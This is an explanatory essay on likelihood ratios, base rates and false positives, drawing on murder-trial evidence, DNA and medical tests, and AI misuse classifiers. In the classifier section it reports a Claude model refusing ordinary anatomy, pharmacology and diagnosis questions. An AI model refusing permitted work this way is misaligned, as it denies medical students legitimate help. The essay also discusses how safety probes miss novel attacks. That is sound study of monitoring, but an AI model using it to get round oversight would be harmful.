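Davis and Follette wrote that when a crime has a low base rate, even traits strongly associated with it have "virtually nil" probative value. In *The Misquantification of Probative Value* (2003), Kaye and Koehler replied that this conclusion depended on an arbitrary and unsuitable measure, and that the same evidence is relevant and diagnostic under a better one, such as the likelihood ratio.

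The invented figures support them. The likelihood ratio is about 4 if every killer was unfaithful (a true-positive rate of 100%), but 1.2 if 30% were. The likelihood ratio therefore distinguishes two cases that the absolute difference fails to separate.

The absolute difference also gives a low score to much better evidence than infidelity. Suppose the account classifier from the first section, with its LR of 8,000, ran on a population in which one account in 100 million was malicious. Its flag would score 0.008 points, a tenth of the maximum for infidelity in the example, although its LR is 2,000 times that of infidelity. If a low score made evidence worthless, no realistic evidence of a sufficiently rare crime would have any value.

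Part of Davis and Follette's case still holds when evidence is measured by the LR, though. Wells (2003) introduces the exchange in *Murder, Extramarital Affairs, and the Issue of Probative Value* and describes their claim as especially likely to hold when the trait is common and the crime is rare. The rarity of the crime doesn't affect the LR, but a common trait has a high FPR, which limits the LR. If a quarter of innocent husbands are unfaithful, infidelity has an LR of at most 4, well below the 8 conventionally considered fairly strong evidence. So infidelity is weak evidence of murder, mostly because so many innocent husbands are unfaithful. A classifier with a very low FPR doesn't have this limit.

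The LR is itself hard to measure. In *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, Allen and Pardo (2007) argued that formal models are much less useful for explaining the value of legal evidence than their builders assume. Their examples included infidelity, carpet fibers and DNA matches. With infidelity, it isn't clear whether to count any affair during the marriage, only an affair still going on when the wife died, or only an affair with a woman who was demanding a divorce. Each has a different frequency among killers and among other husbands, and therefore a different LR, and nobody is likely to have statistics for the narrower descriptions. It is much easier to argue that the LR for infidelity is above 1 than to estimate its value.

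Legal scholars have not settled this dispute. Kaye, Allen and Pardo were among the ten who argued about probative value and Bayesian reasoning in *Bayes Wars Redivivus* (Park, Tillers and colleagues, 2010).

### Which husbands to count

Davis and Follette's calculation was about husbands in general, nearly all of whom have living wives, but in a murder trial the wife is already dead. The same issue had come up in the trial of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson. *Character Evidence Issues in the O.J. Simpson Case* (Park, 1996) describes the argument.

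O.J. Simpson's lawyers asked the judge to exclude evidence that he had beaten, humiliated and stalked Nicole Brown Simpson. They argued that fewer than 0.1% of batterers go on to kill their spouses. Alan Dershowitz, who helped write the defense brief, repeated the argument on television in January 1995. He said there were between two million and perhaps five million cases of spousal abuse a year but only about 1,500 spousal murders, and called the evidence "massively irrelevant". His numbers imply that between 0.03% and 0.075% of cases of abuse end in murder. The judge admitted much of the evidence, including photographs of a beating that led to Simpson's 1989 conviction for spousal abuse. The jury acquitted him of murder.

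Park replies that, by the same reasoning, a love triangle would be irrelevant in any murder trial, because very few people kill their romantic rivals. Dershowitz's figure is the probability that a man will murder his wife if we know only that he battered her. But a jury also knows that somebody murdered her, so the more useful figure is how often the husband is the killer when a battered wife is murdered. In *Nature* in 1995, the statistician I. J. Good used Dershowitz's statistics and figures from the *World Almanac* to estimate this at between one third and one half of cases.

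Good's estimate and Dershowitz's figure are compatible. Both men count the killings by battering husbands, but Dershowitz divides them by all cases of abuse, while Good divides them by the murders of battered wives. If Good's probability is one half, somebody else murders one battered wife for every one whose husband murders her. If it is one third, somebody else murders two.

Good's answer shows that a battering husband can be a serious suspect, but it doesn't measure how much the battering adds to the case against him. That would require knowing the probability that a husband with no history of violence is the killer. The prosecutors in the Simpson case cited statistics that husbands or boyfriends had killed between a third and a half of all female murder victims, the same range as Good's. If that range also held for murdered wives, knowing about the battering would add little or nothing.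 The two figures cover different groups of women, so they don't prove this, but they do show that Good's number can't be used to measure how strongly the battering supports guilt.

Park also points out that the more common domestic violence is, the less it distinguishes one husband from the rest. Simpson's lawyers made a misleading argument from the rarity of murder, but they also cited the prevalence of domestic violence, which was a sound argument because it concerns the false-positive rate.

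Another invented example separates the choice of measure from the choice of population. Of a million husbands, 100,000 have battered their wives. Over some period, 600 wives were murdered, 100 by their husbands and 500 by other people. Of the 100 husbands who killed their wives, 50 were batterers. Of the 500 innocent husbands of murdered wives, 50 were batterers, the same one-in-ten share as among innocent husbands in general.

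| | All husbands | Husbands of murdered wives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of husbands | 1,000,000 | 600 |
| Killers | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 16.7% |
| LR of battering | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of guilt, batterers | 0.05% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt, non-batterers | 0.006% | 10% |
| Absolute difference | 0.044 points | 40 points |

The numbers are chosen to agree with both Dershowitz and Good. In the left-hand column, 99.95% of batterers are not killers, and in the right-hand column half of them are. (If other people had committed only half as many murders, with the same one in ten of the innocent husbands being batterers, the 50% would be 67%.)

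Davis and Follette measure probative value by the absolute difference, which is 40 percentage points when the population is husbands of murdered wives. The evidence has almost no probative value only if one uses this measure and also takes all husbands as the population. Either Kaye and Koehler's change of measure or Good's change of population is enough to make the evidence look worth hearing.

The LR is the same in both columns only because the example makes battering equally common among innocent husbands in each. That might be false, since couples in violent neighborhoods might have both more battering and more murders by strangers. If 100 of the 500 innocent husbands of murdered wives were batterers, the FPR in that group would be 20%, the LR would be 2.5, and the probability of guilt for a batterer would be one third. So a change of population can alter the LR as well as the base rate,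 because it changes the innocent cases on which the FPR is measured.

### Motive evidence in a real trial

Richard Friedman and Roger Park wrote the other reply in the journal, *Sometimes What Everybody Thinks They Know Is True* (2003). They defend evidence that a husband had affairs, insured his wife's life heavily, or battered her. They agree that it would be foolish to predict from such evidence alone that a man will murder his wife. But they argue that the evidence can be quite probative when combined with the other evidence in a realistic case.

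They analyze two kinds of case. In one, the wife was almost certainly murdered and the question is who did it, as in the right-hand column of the table. In the other, she may have died by accident. The relevant population is then wives who died in similar circumstances, such as a fall from a cliff. Suppose husbands killed 50 of 1,000 such wives and the rest died by accident. The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 19. Evidence with an LR of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 19 and the probability of guilt from 5% to about 21%, so an accident is still the more likely explanation.

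Davis and Follette based their article on a real case in which the court excluded testimony from Davis. The case appears to be that of Michael Franklin, whom a California jury convicted of murder in August 2000. Both sides cite a book about him, and Friedman and Park also cite newspaper reports of his trial. Friedman and Park argue that the court was right to exclude testimony based on the article's analysis, because it would have been misleading and unhelpful.

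The table gives a good reason to agree with them, but the conviction doesn't settle the question, because a guilty verdict doesn't show how strong any one piece of evidence was. A juror who heard that unfaithful husbands are less than 0.1 percent more likely to kill their wives could easily conclude that infidelity hardly mattered in this case. The statistic doesn't support that conclusion, because it describes a population in which almost every wife is alive.

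### The rejoinder

In their rejoinder, Davis and Follette say that Friedman and Park's criticisms and examples largely depend on violating the presumption of innocence. The worry is understandable, because in the right-hand column of the table a husband has a one in six chance of being guilty before anyone has given evidence about him in particular.

But a juror who starts from all husbands still has to account for the murder, which is itself evidence. A wife is certain to be among the murder victims if her husband killed her, and has a 500 in 999,900 chance (about 0.05%) of being among them if he didn't. Her murder therefore has an LR of about 2,000, which turns the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into 1 to 5, the same odds as in the right-hand column. The presumption of innocence may be a good reason to make the prosecution prove its case and to be careful about the prior odds, but it isn't a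 reason to ignore the murder. The battering multiplies the odds by the same LR whatever odds a juror starts from.

Davis and Follette make a stronger case when they recommend presenting evidence in a way that shows how the value of a new item depends on what is already known. For all husbands in the table, the battering alone raises the probability of guilt from 0.01% to 0.05%. If the jury has already heard independent forensic evidence with an LR of 1,000, the probability starts at about 9% and the battering raises it to 33%. The LR is 5 both times, but the battering adds 0.04 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. How much the evidence will change a juror's final belief therefore depends on the other evidence as well as the LR.

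They also propose a "probable cause" standard, under which a court would admit potentially prejudicial evidence only if there was other substantial evidence of guilt. In practice this may be close to the position of Friedman and Park, who defend motive evidence mainly in combination with other evidence. The order in which jurors hear the evidence doesn't change the final odds, because 5 times 1,000 equals 1,000 times 5. So the standard has to rest on the psychological claim that jurors give motive evidence more weight than it deserves.

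Two researchers in South Korea, 박 and 한, tested this claim in *범행동기 증거의 증명력* ("The Probative Value of Motive Evidence"). They had 131 people read about a man on trial for killing his wife, and adding motive evidence did not make the readers more likely to judge him guilty. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because each of the six versions of the story had only about 22 readers. Park worries about the opposite mistake, that jurors expect to hear about a motive in a murder trial and may wrongly infer that there was none if a judge excludes the evidence.

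### Trials and screening

When a classifier checks every account on a service, an estimate of malice should start from the rate among all accounts, although starting from the whole population is a mistake in a murder trial. Before the flag appears, nobody has reported a crime and nothing distinguishes the account from the other ten million. Davis and Follette's warning is sound in this case, because the flag is strong evidence but still leaves malice improbable.

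The prior is higher if the service runs the classifier only on accounts that somebody has accused of fraud. If one accused account in 100 is malicious, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and an LR of 8,000 raises the probability to about 99%. But the same problem arises as with the batterers. Innocent people who attract complaints may write messages that look more like fraud than other people's do, and if so, the FPR measured on ordinary accounts is too low for them.

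## Stating what the flag is evidence of: harmful content, malicious intent and innocent look-alikes

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag depends on which two hypotheses it compares. The account example in the first section compared malicious people with everyone else, but developers train most misuse classifiers on text labeled harmful or harmless, so the classifiers respond to what a conversation contains. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network, a consultant the company pays to test it, and a novelist writing about either of them may all type the same question.

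### Content and intent

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) is about detecting harmful intent, but one classifier in its evaluation mostly judges content. This classifier is a language model instructed to decide whether a conversation involves biological weapons. It must answer yes if the conversation gives usable guidance for an attack, even if framed as academic or hypothetical. It may answer no if the purpose is clearly medical, educational or defensive and the conversation contains no such guidance. A professor with good reasons for asking would therefore get a yes if the conversation contained such guidance.

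That is a sensible rule for deciding what a model should answer, because dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a well-meaning person asks for them. But we can infer much less from it about why the person asked. A flag for content is evidence of malice only because malicious people produce such content more often than others do. Even a classifier that recognized harmful content perfectly would have a false-positive rate (FPR) for malice equal to the share of benign people who produce that content.

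Sometimes the innocent content isn't even similar to the target. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined refusals by one of Anthropic's language models. Anthropic's documentation describes a biology and chemistry classifier for content that could help malicious users, with an example about pathogen design. But the model refused ordinary anatomy and pharmacology questions from medical exams, as well as requests to diagnose standard inherited metabolic diseases from lists of symptoms. The study couldn't determine whether the classifier caused these refusals. Whatever the cause, anyone who treated a refusal as a sign of malicious intent would suspect medical students who asked such questions.

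One remedy is to have the classifier respond to fewer topics. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) built the *BioTIER* benchmark because some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse harmless science questions. It sorts biological topics into three sets, from a few that could contribute to a catastrophe to a broad range of benign and useful knowledge. A classifier that responded only to the narrowest set would flag far fewer innocent people, but it would still flag researchers who work on those topics.

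### Two thousand professionals

Suppose the service with ten million accounts has 100 malicious users, as before, and also 2,000 innocent professionals whose work involves the material the classifier looks for. The classifier flags 80% of the malicious accounts, 30% of the professionals and 0.001% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 80% | 80 |
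| Innocent professionals | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Everyone else | 9,997,900 | 0.001% | 100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.0078% | 780 |

The classifier flags 700 of the 9,999,900 benign accounts, so its FPR is 0.007% and its LR is about 11,400. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 80 in 780, or about 10%. The classifier in the first section had a lower LR (8,000) and a lower PPV (7.4%).

The LR is very different if we compare malicious users with only one of the benign groups. It is 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.7, against the professionals, which is weak evidence, and 80,000 against everyone else.

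Suppose also that all 600 flagged professionals wrote the kind of material the classifier is meant to find. The classifier is then right about the content of 680 of the 780 flagged accounts, or 87%, but right about malice in only 10%. If the service checks its flags by asking reviewers whether the text is harmful, it will measure the 87%. The reviewers could answer correctly every time and still not learn that most of the flagged users were professionals doing their jobs.

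With more than two groups, it is easier to use odds for all of them at once. Before the flag, the odds of malicious to professional to everyone else are 100 : 2,000 : 9,997,900. Multiplying each number by that group's chance of a flag gives

(100 × 0.8) : (2,000 × 0.3) : (9,997,900 × 0.00001) = 80 : 600 : 100.

The flag has ruled out nearly all the ordinary users, but it has done much less to separate malicious users from professionals. The odds that a flagged user is malicious rather than a professional have risen only from 1:20 to 1:7.5. A reviewer who opens a flagged account will usually need to know which of the two the user is. The LR of 11,400 doesn't help with that, but other evidence might, such as proof that the account holder works for a security company.

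### The false-positive rate is an average

Statisticians call "not malicious" a *composite hypothesis*, because it covers several possibilities under which the flag has different probabilities. The FPR is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how common each kind of benign account is:

FPR = *w*₁ × FPR₁ + *w*₂ × FPR₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of benign accounts that belong to the first kind, FPR₁ is the share of that kind that the classifier flags, and so on. In the example,

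FPR = 0.0002 × 0.3 + 0.9998 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00006 + 0.00001 = 0.00007.

Only one benign account in 5,000 belongs to a professional, but the professionals contribute six sevenths of the FPR. Dividing the general formula by the true-positive rate (TPR) gives a similar rule for the LR:

1 / LR = *w*₁ / LR₁ + *w*₂ / LR₂ + …

The small LRs have the largest reciprocals, so a rare group with a low LR can determine most of the result.

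The LR therefore depends on how many professionals use the service, even if the classifier flags each kind of account at the same rate. The table holds malicious accounts at 100 out of ten million and varies only the number of professionals.

| Professionals | FPR | LR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 80,000 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 0.007% | 11,400 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.061% | 1,300 | 1.3% |

Although the likelihood ratio doesn't change with the base rate of malice, it does change with the mix of different kinds of benign account.

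The same thing happens with DNA. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition*, a set of lecture slides, considers a suspect whose DNA matches a sample from a crime. An unrelated man has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of matching, and a brother of the suspect about 1 in 100. If every man was equally likely to be the culprit before the test, two untested brothers leave more doubt about the suspect than 10,000 untested unrelated men (2/100 expected matches against 10,000/1,000,000).

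### Leaving out an alternative

Comparing malice with one specific alternative avoids the composite hypothesis but can go wrong, as Mackor and Prakken show with a court case in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*. A Dutch couple had 56 car collisions in 74 months, and prosecutors charged them with causing the collisions deliberately to defraud insurers. A forensic expert compared two hypotheses. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and many of the collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that they had an extremely high risk and every collision was a coincidence. The expert put the LR above one million.

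The two hypotheses don't cover every possibility. For instance, the couple could have been normal drivers whose collisions were all accidental. Mackor and Prakken argue that a court can't derive a probability of guilt from the LR here, because a hypothesis that the expert left out may be true. They also found that the first hypothesis tacitly assumed 56 deliberate collisions. This assumption made the evidence very probable under that hypothesis, but made the hypothesis much less probable beforehand, since very few people would deliberately crash 56 times. The courts had convicted the couple twice, and a further appeal was pending when the paper was written. Mackor and Prakken don't claim that the verdict was wrong, since witnesses had also described the collisions as intentional.

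The account example shows how large an error can result from leaving out a hypothesis. Comparing malicious users only with ordinary users gives an LR of 80,000 and prior odds of 100 to 9,997,900. If those were the only two groups, the probability of malice would be 44%, but the correct figure is 10%.

The LR can depend on how the hypotheses are worded, even when they cover every possibility. Mackor and Prakken discuss the English case of Sally Clark, who was convicted of murdering her two baby sons and later cleared on appeal. The statistician Philip Dawid analyzed the deaths in two ways. Suppose that two babies in such a family die of unexplained natural causes once in 850,000 cases, and that a mother kills two babies once in 1.7 million. If the hypotheses are that she killed them and that she didn't, the deaths have an LR of 850,000, because babies whose mother hasn't killed them almost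 always live. The prior odds are about 1 to 1.7 million, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2. If the hypotheses are that the babies were murdered and that they died naturally, both imply the deaths, so the LR is 1. The prior odds are then 1 to 2, and the posterior odds are the same.

The LR is 850,000 in one analysis and 1 in the other, but the probability of guilt is 33% in both. The second analysis assumes that either both babies were murdered or both died naturally, which Mackor and Prakken accept only as an assumption that further evidence could overturn. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) similarly argues, about a dispute over DNA matches, that focusing on the posterior odds avoids certain fundamental difficulties with the LR. An LR for a flag therefore means little unless whoever reports it also states the two hypotheses it compares.

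### Spectrum effects in medicine

A medical test's error rates depend on which patients take it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces this idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies of a test could mislead if they included too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. Few biological markers are specific to one disease, so conditions close to the target disease produce false positives, and the likelihood ratio (LR) varies as a result. In one study that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had an LR of 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

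They also give a hypothetical example that resembles a common way to test classifiers. Researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and healthy controls from an orthopedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where mild infections and similar illnesses are common, they are 72% and 92%. The LR falls from 32 to 9, and at a base rate of 10% the PPV falls from 78% to 50%. Testing a misuse classifier on blatant requests for help with crime and on harmless requests such as recipes would overstate its accuracy in the same way.

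Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors use a high level of it to diagnose heart attacks. People with poor kidney function often have high levels without having a heart attack, so they are this test's innocent look-alikes. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Risk Stratification of Patients With Renal Impairment* (Miller-Hodges, Anand and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in 4,726 patients with suspected heart attacks at three Scottish hospitals.

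| | Normal kidneys | Impaired kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,822 | 904 |
| Base rate of heart attack | 12% | 23% |
| FPR | 7.9% | 29.1% |
| PPV | 62.4% | 50.0% |

The test caught nearly all heart attacks in both groups. The figures imply an LR of about 12.6 for patients with normal kidneys and 3.4 for those with impaired kidneys. The PPV was lower for patients with impaired kidneys, despite a base rate roughly twice as high, because their FPR was higher. About 17% of the patients without a heart attack had impaired kidneys, and the overall FPR was about 11.5%, between the rates for the two groups. In a hospital where half of the patients without a heart attack had impaired kidneys, the overall FPR would be about 18.5% with the same test and threshold.

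Group differences can be even larger. *Diagnostic performance of point-of-care and central laboratory cardiac troponin assays* found that another troponin test had an FPR of 23% in patients with normal kidney function and 94% in those with severely restricted function. With an FPR of 94%, the LR can't exceed 1.07, so a positive result in the second group was practically worthless.

The difference between content and intent has a parallel in the troponin test. Many of the false positives in the Scottish study came from patients whose heart muscle was damaged, but not by the type of heart attack the researchers were looking for. When they also counted a second type, which occurs when the heart needs more oxygen than it is getting, the FPR for patients with impaired kidneys fell from 29.1% to 22.0%, because some of the same blood results were no longer errors.

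### Errors outside the test

A test on benign cases can measure only the kinds of error that occur in those cases. If other kinds occur in practice, they limit the likelihood ratio, however good the classifier is. The standard example is laboratory error in DNA matching.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene. If the suspect isn't the source, there are two ways this could have happened. The suspect could share the profile by coincidence, with probability *m*. If not, the laboratory could have reported a match by mistake, with probability *e*, perhaps because somebody switched two samples. Assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match,

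LR = 1 / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*).

If the probability of a coincidental match is one in a billion and the laboratory makes no errors, the LR is a billion. If the laboratory's error rate is 1 in 1,000, the LR is about 1,000. A more detailed DNA profile would make a coincidental match even less likely, but the LR would stay at about 1,000 because nearly all the remaining doubt is about laboratory error. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, a reported match with that LR would raise the odds to about even.

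Such errors happen. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted a man of rape partly because of a reported DNA match. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA fully from the attacker's and had mistaken the mixture for one person's profile. Later tests excluded the convicted man.

Flags have comparable problems. Someone may have stolen the account, a family member may have used it, or a logging fault may have attached the flag to the wrong customer. Suppose this happens to one benign account in 10,000, on top of the errors in the earlier example. That adds about 1,000 false flags, which lowers the LR from 11,400 to 4,700 and the PPV from 10% to 4.5%. Even if the classifier never made a mistake, the LR could not exceed 0.8 / 0.0001, or 8,000. If the account was stolen, the flag may be right about the content and the writer's intent but wrong about the account holder.

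### Separate rates for hard cases

The practical response to look-alikes is to measure the FPR on them separately, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did for Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this field partly because harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems.

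Their ordinary prompts came from coding tasks, and their long prompts added large amounts of harmless code. Cybersecurity experts also assembled *hard negatives*, which are benign requests that look like attacks, such as questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for weaknesses, and queries from students on security courses. Another set contained longer conversations about security that never became malicious. The table gives the FPR of the probe they selected for further study and of two Gemini models instructed to do the same job.

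| Benign prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, long | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Hard, short | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Hard, several turns | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |

The probe flags short hard cases almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. It caught roughly nine in ten short attacks in the test, so its likelihood ratio is about 130 against ordinary short prompts and about 14 against hard ones. The hard sets seem to have been small (11.48% matches 7 flags in 61 conversations), so sampling error could have changed their flag rates considerably.

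Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the same share of the short attacks as the probe, but it had a lower FPR on ordinary prompts and a higher one on hard cases. Which has the higher LR therefore depends on the service's mix of benign prompts. By these figures, the probe has the lower overall FPR on short prompts if hard cases, here security questions, make up more than about 5% of the benign ones, and Flash does if they are rarer.

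Lowering a classifier's FPR on ordinary traffic makes it more likely that a falsely flagged person is a look-alike. If 1% of benign short prompts were look-alikes, they would produce only about 9% of the probe's false flags, because the probe also makes many mistakes on ordinary prompts. In the example with 2,000 professionals, that group made up only 0.02% of benign accounts but produced 86% of the false flags, because the classifier almost never flagged anyone else.

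Developers may even choose this outcome. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they gave false flags on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of false flags on hard cases, because they considered occasional mistakes on hard cases acceptable. This weighting is reasonable if a flag only blocks one answer or sends the prompt to a second check, but it is harder to defend if someone treats the flag as evidence about a person, because the mistakes fall mainly on people who work in security or study it.

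These rates are also per prompt, while a judgment about malice is usually about a person. If the probe's errors are independent, someone who sends five short hard prompts has about a 29% chance of at least one flag, which is close to the 30% in the example. The more a professional uses the service, the more likely a false flag becomes.

### Known and new attacks

The TPR is also an average. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that a medical test's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the people tested. Malicious users similarly vary in how careful they are. Suppose 70 of the 100 malicious accounts belong to careless people and 30 to careful people, and the classifier catches 95% of the careless and 45% of the careful. The TPR is 80%, but it would be lower on a service that attracted a larger share of careful people.

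Developers usually measure the TPR on attacks they already know about, but people who want to evade a classifier have a reason to try different ones. The measured TPR may therefore overstate the TPR on new attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that their probe missed a considerably larger share of newly generated attacks than of familiar ones.

If the TPR on new attacks were 40% instead of 80%, the LR in the professionals example would fall from 11,400 to 5,700, and the PPV from 10% to about 5%. Overlooking the 2,000 professionals would be a larger error, because it would make the LR seven times too high.

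## Estimating the likelihood ratio when few or no false positives are seen

A very low FPR is hard to measure because a test may produce no false positives. Suppose a new classifier flags none of 20,000 known benign accounts and 80% of known malicious accounts. On the service where it will run, one account in 100,000 is malicious. Calculated from the observed FPR of zero, the LR is infinite and the PPV is 100%.

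Those figures are not credible. The account classifier from the first section has an FPR of 0.01%, and about 93% of its flags are wrong. It would still have a 13.5% chance (0.9999^20,000) of passing this test by flagging none of the 20,000 benign accounts.

### Zero by logic and zero in a test

An FPR must be zero if the hypothesis only describes what the classifier detects. For example, a program might flag exactly the accounts that have sent a particular sentence. If the hypothesis is that an account has sent that sentence, false positives are impossible, so the LR is infinite and a flag proves the hypothesis. A flag for malicious intent can't have this guarantee, because an innocent person could type any text that a criminal could. When no benign account in a test gets a flag, the FPR is probably small, but the engineers still have to estimate how small.

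If evaluators removed flagged accounts from the benign set because the flags looked suspicious, they would have found no false positives whatever the false-positive rate was. Also, if 20,000 benign messages came from only 500 people, they may provide little more evidence than 500 independent cases, since a person who triggers the classifier once is likely to do so again.

### The rule of three

If the FPR is *f*, the chance that a classifier flags none of *n* independent benign accounts is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *f* grows. The *rule of three* finds the value of *f* at which it has fallen to 5%:

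(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the FPR were above 3 / *n*, the chance of seeing no false positives would be less than one in twenty, so statisticians call 3 / *n* the upper 95% confidence limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. It credits the rule to the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

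For 20,000 accounts the limit is 3 / 20,000, or 0.015%. The LR is then at least 0.8 / 0.00015, or 5,333, and the PPV is at least 5.1%. So even if the classifier made no false positives in the test, about 19 in 20 of its flags on the service could be wrong.

A PPV of 50% needs an LR of 99,999 at this base rate, so the FPR can be at most 0.8 / 99,999, or about 0.000008. Setting 3 / *n* equal to that, the engineers would need about 375,000 benign accounts without a single flag, almost 19 times as many as they tested. If one account were flagged, the upper limit would be 4.74 / *n* instead of 3 / *n*, and they would need about 593,000.

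All of these accounts have to be benign. A random sample of 375,000 accounts from the service would contain three or four malicious ones, and the classifier would flag about three of them. Someone would have to investigate each flagged account well enough to tell whether the flag was a mistake. Counting the true flags as errors would make the classifier look too weak for a flag to raise the probability of malicious intent to 50%, while assuming that every flag was correct would guarantee a count of zero false positives.

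*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining confidence limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose the classifier consists of five detectors, none of which flagged any of the 20,000 accounts. Each detector has a limit of 3 / 20,000, so the five add up to 15 / 20,000. But the classifier as a whole also flagged no accounts, so its limit, calculated directly, is only 3 / 20,000.

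Comparing classifiers by their upper limits can also mislead. An old classifier that wrongly flagged 99 of a million benign accounts has an upper limit of about 0.012%. That is lower than the new classifier's 0.015%, so an engineer who compared limits would keep the old one. But the old classifier's limit may be lower only because it has had 50 times as much testing.

### Priors on the false-positive rate

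A Bayesian treats the FPR as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, which the test results update. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It works as if the engineers had already seen *a* flagged and *b* unflagged benign accounts before the test began. If the test then finds *x* flags among *n* benign accounts, the average of the updated distribution is

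mean FPR = (*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

The uniform prior, which makes every FPR from 0 to 100% equally probable before the test, has *a* = *b* = 1. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = 0.5. Its appeal is that the rule used to derive it gives equivalent priors whether the error rate is expressed as a probability or as odds. Here are the results for the clean test of 20,000 accounts, with the number of benign accounts the classifier would flag on a service with ten million users.

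| Method | FPR | LR | PPV | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | infinite | 100% | 0 |
| Rule of three | at most 1 in 6,667 | at least 5,333 | at least 5.1% | at most 1,500 |
| Uniform prior | 1 in 20,002 | 16,000 | 14% | 500 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 40,002 | 32,000 | 24% | 250 |

The classifier flags the same 80 malicious accounts in every row, and only the estimate of its mistakes changes.

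After a test with no false positives, the mean FPR is close to *a* / *n*, so the LR is close to TPR × *n* / *a*. The analyst chooses *a*, and halving it doubles the LR. An *a* of 0.1 would raise the LR to 160,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice for this reason. The difference shrinks quickly once a test produces some false positives. With one false positive in 20,000, the uniform prior gives an LR of 8,000 and the Jeffreys prior gives 10,700. With ten, they give 1,455 and 1,524.

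The paper recommends a prior that candidly represents what people know over a conservative one. Suppose an earlier version of the classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 30,000 benign accounts, and the engineers expect the new version to behave similarly. They could use *a* = 3 and *b* = 29,997. After the clean test, the mean FPR is 3 in 50,000, the LR is 13,300 and the PPV is 12%. If they had good reason to think the new version was much better, they would give the old result less weight.

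Sometimes we can get the uniform prior's answer without assuming a prior. Many classifiers give each account a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the engineers set the threshold at the highest score among their 20,000 benign accounts, so that none of them is flagged. A new benign account will be flagged only if it outscores them all. If the new account is of the same kind as the others and there are no ties, each of the 20,001 accounts is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false flag is then 1 in 20,001, and the LR is again about 16,000. This reasoning fails if the engineers also trained the classifier on those accounts, because it may have learned to give them low scores.

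Priors also turn 0/0 into an ordinary number, but that number is worthless. Suppose a classifier flags none of 20,000 benign accounts and none of 50 malicious ones. With uniform priors, the mean TPR is 1/52 and the mean FPR is 1/20,002, so the LR is 385. This figure is little more than the ratio of the two sample sizes, though it looks like fairly strong evidence. The rule of three is less misleading here because it puts only an upper limit on each rate, and so puts no lower limit above zero on the LR.

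### Averaging the rates, not the ratio

When the FPR is uncertain, averaging the LRs calculated for each possible rate can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the TPR is 80% and the FPR is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The two LRs are 800 and 800,000, and their average is 400,400. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that would make the PPV 80%.

To check this, imagine two services with ten million accounts each, of which 100 are malicious. The worse classifier produces 80 correct flags and 10,000 false ones on one service, and the better classifier produces 80 correct flags and 10 false ones on the other. Of the 10,170 flags, 160 are correct, or 1.6%. The average LR was so misleading because a flag is also evidence that the classifier is the worse one, which produces nearly all the flags.

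The right calculation uses the probability of a flag on a malicious account and on a benign account, given everything the engineers know. Each is an average over the possible rates, so

LR = mean TPR / mean FPR.

In the example, the mean FPR is 0.05005%, which gives an LR of about 1,600 and a PPV of 1.6%, matching the count. The table for the clean test uses the same formula.

For a clean test with a uniform prior, the average of the ratio isn't even finite. The probability density of the FPR near zero is about 20,000. The FPRs between *f* / 10 and *f* therefore contribute about

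∫ (0.8 / *f*) × 20,000 d*f* = 16,000 × ln 10 ≈ 37,000

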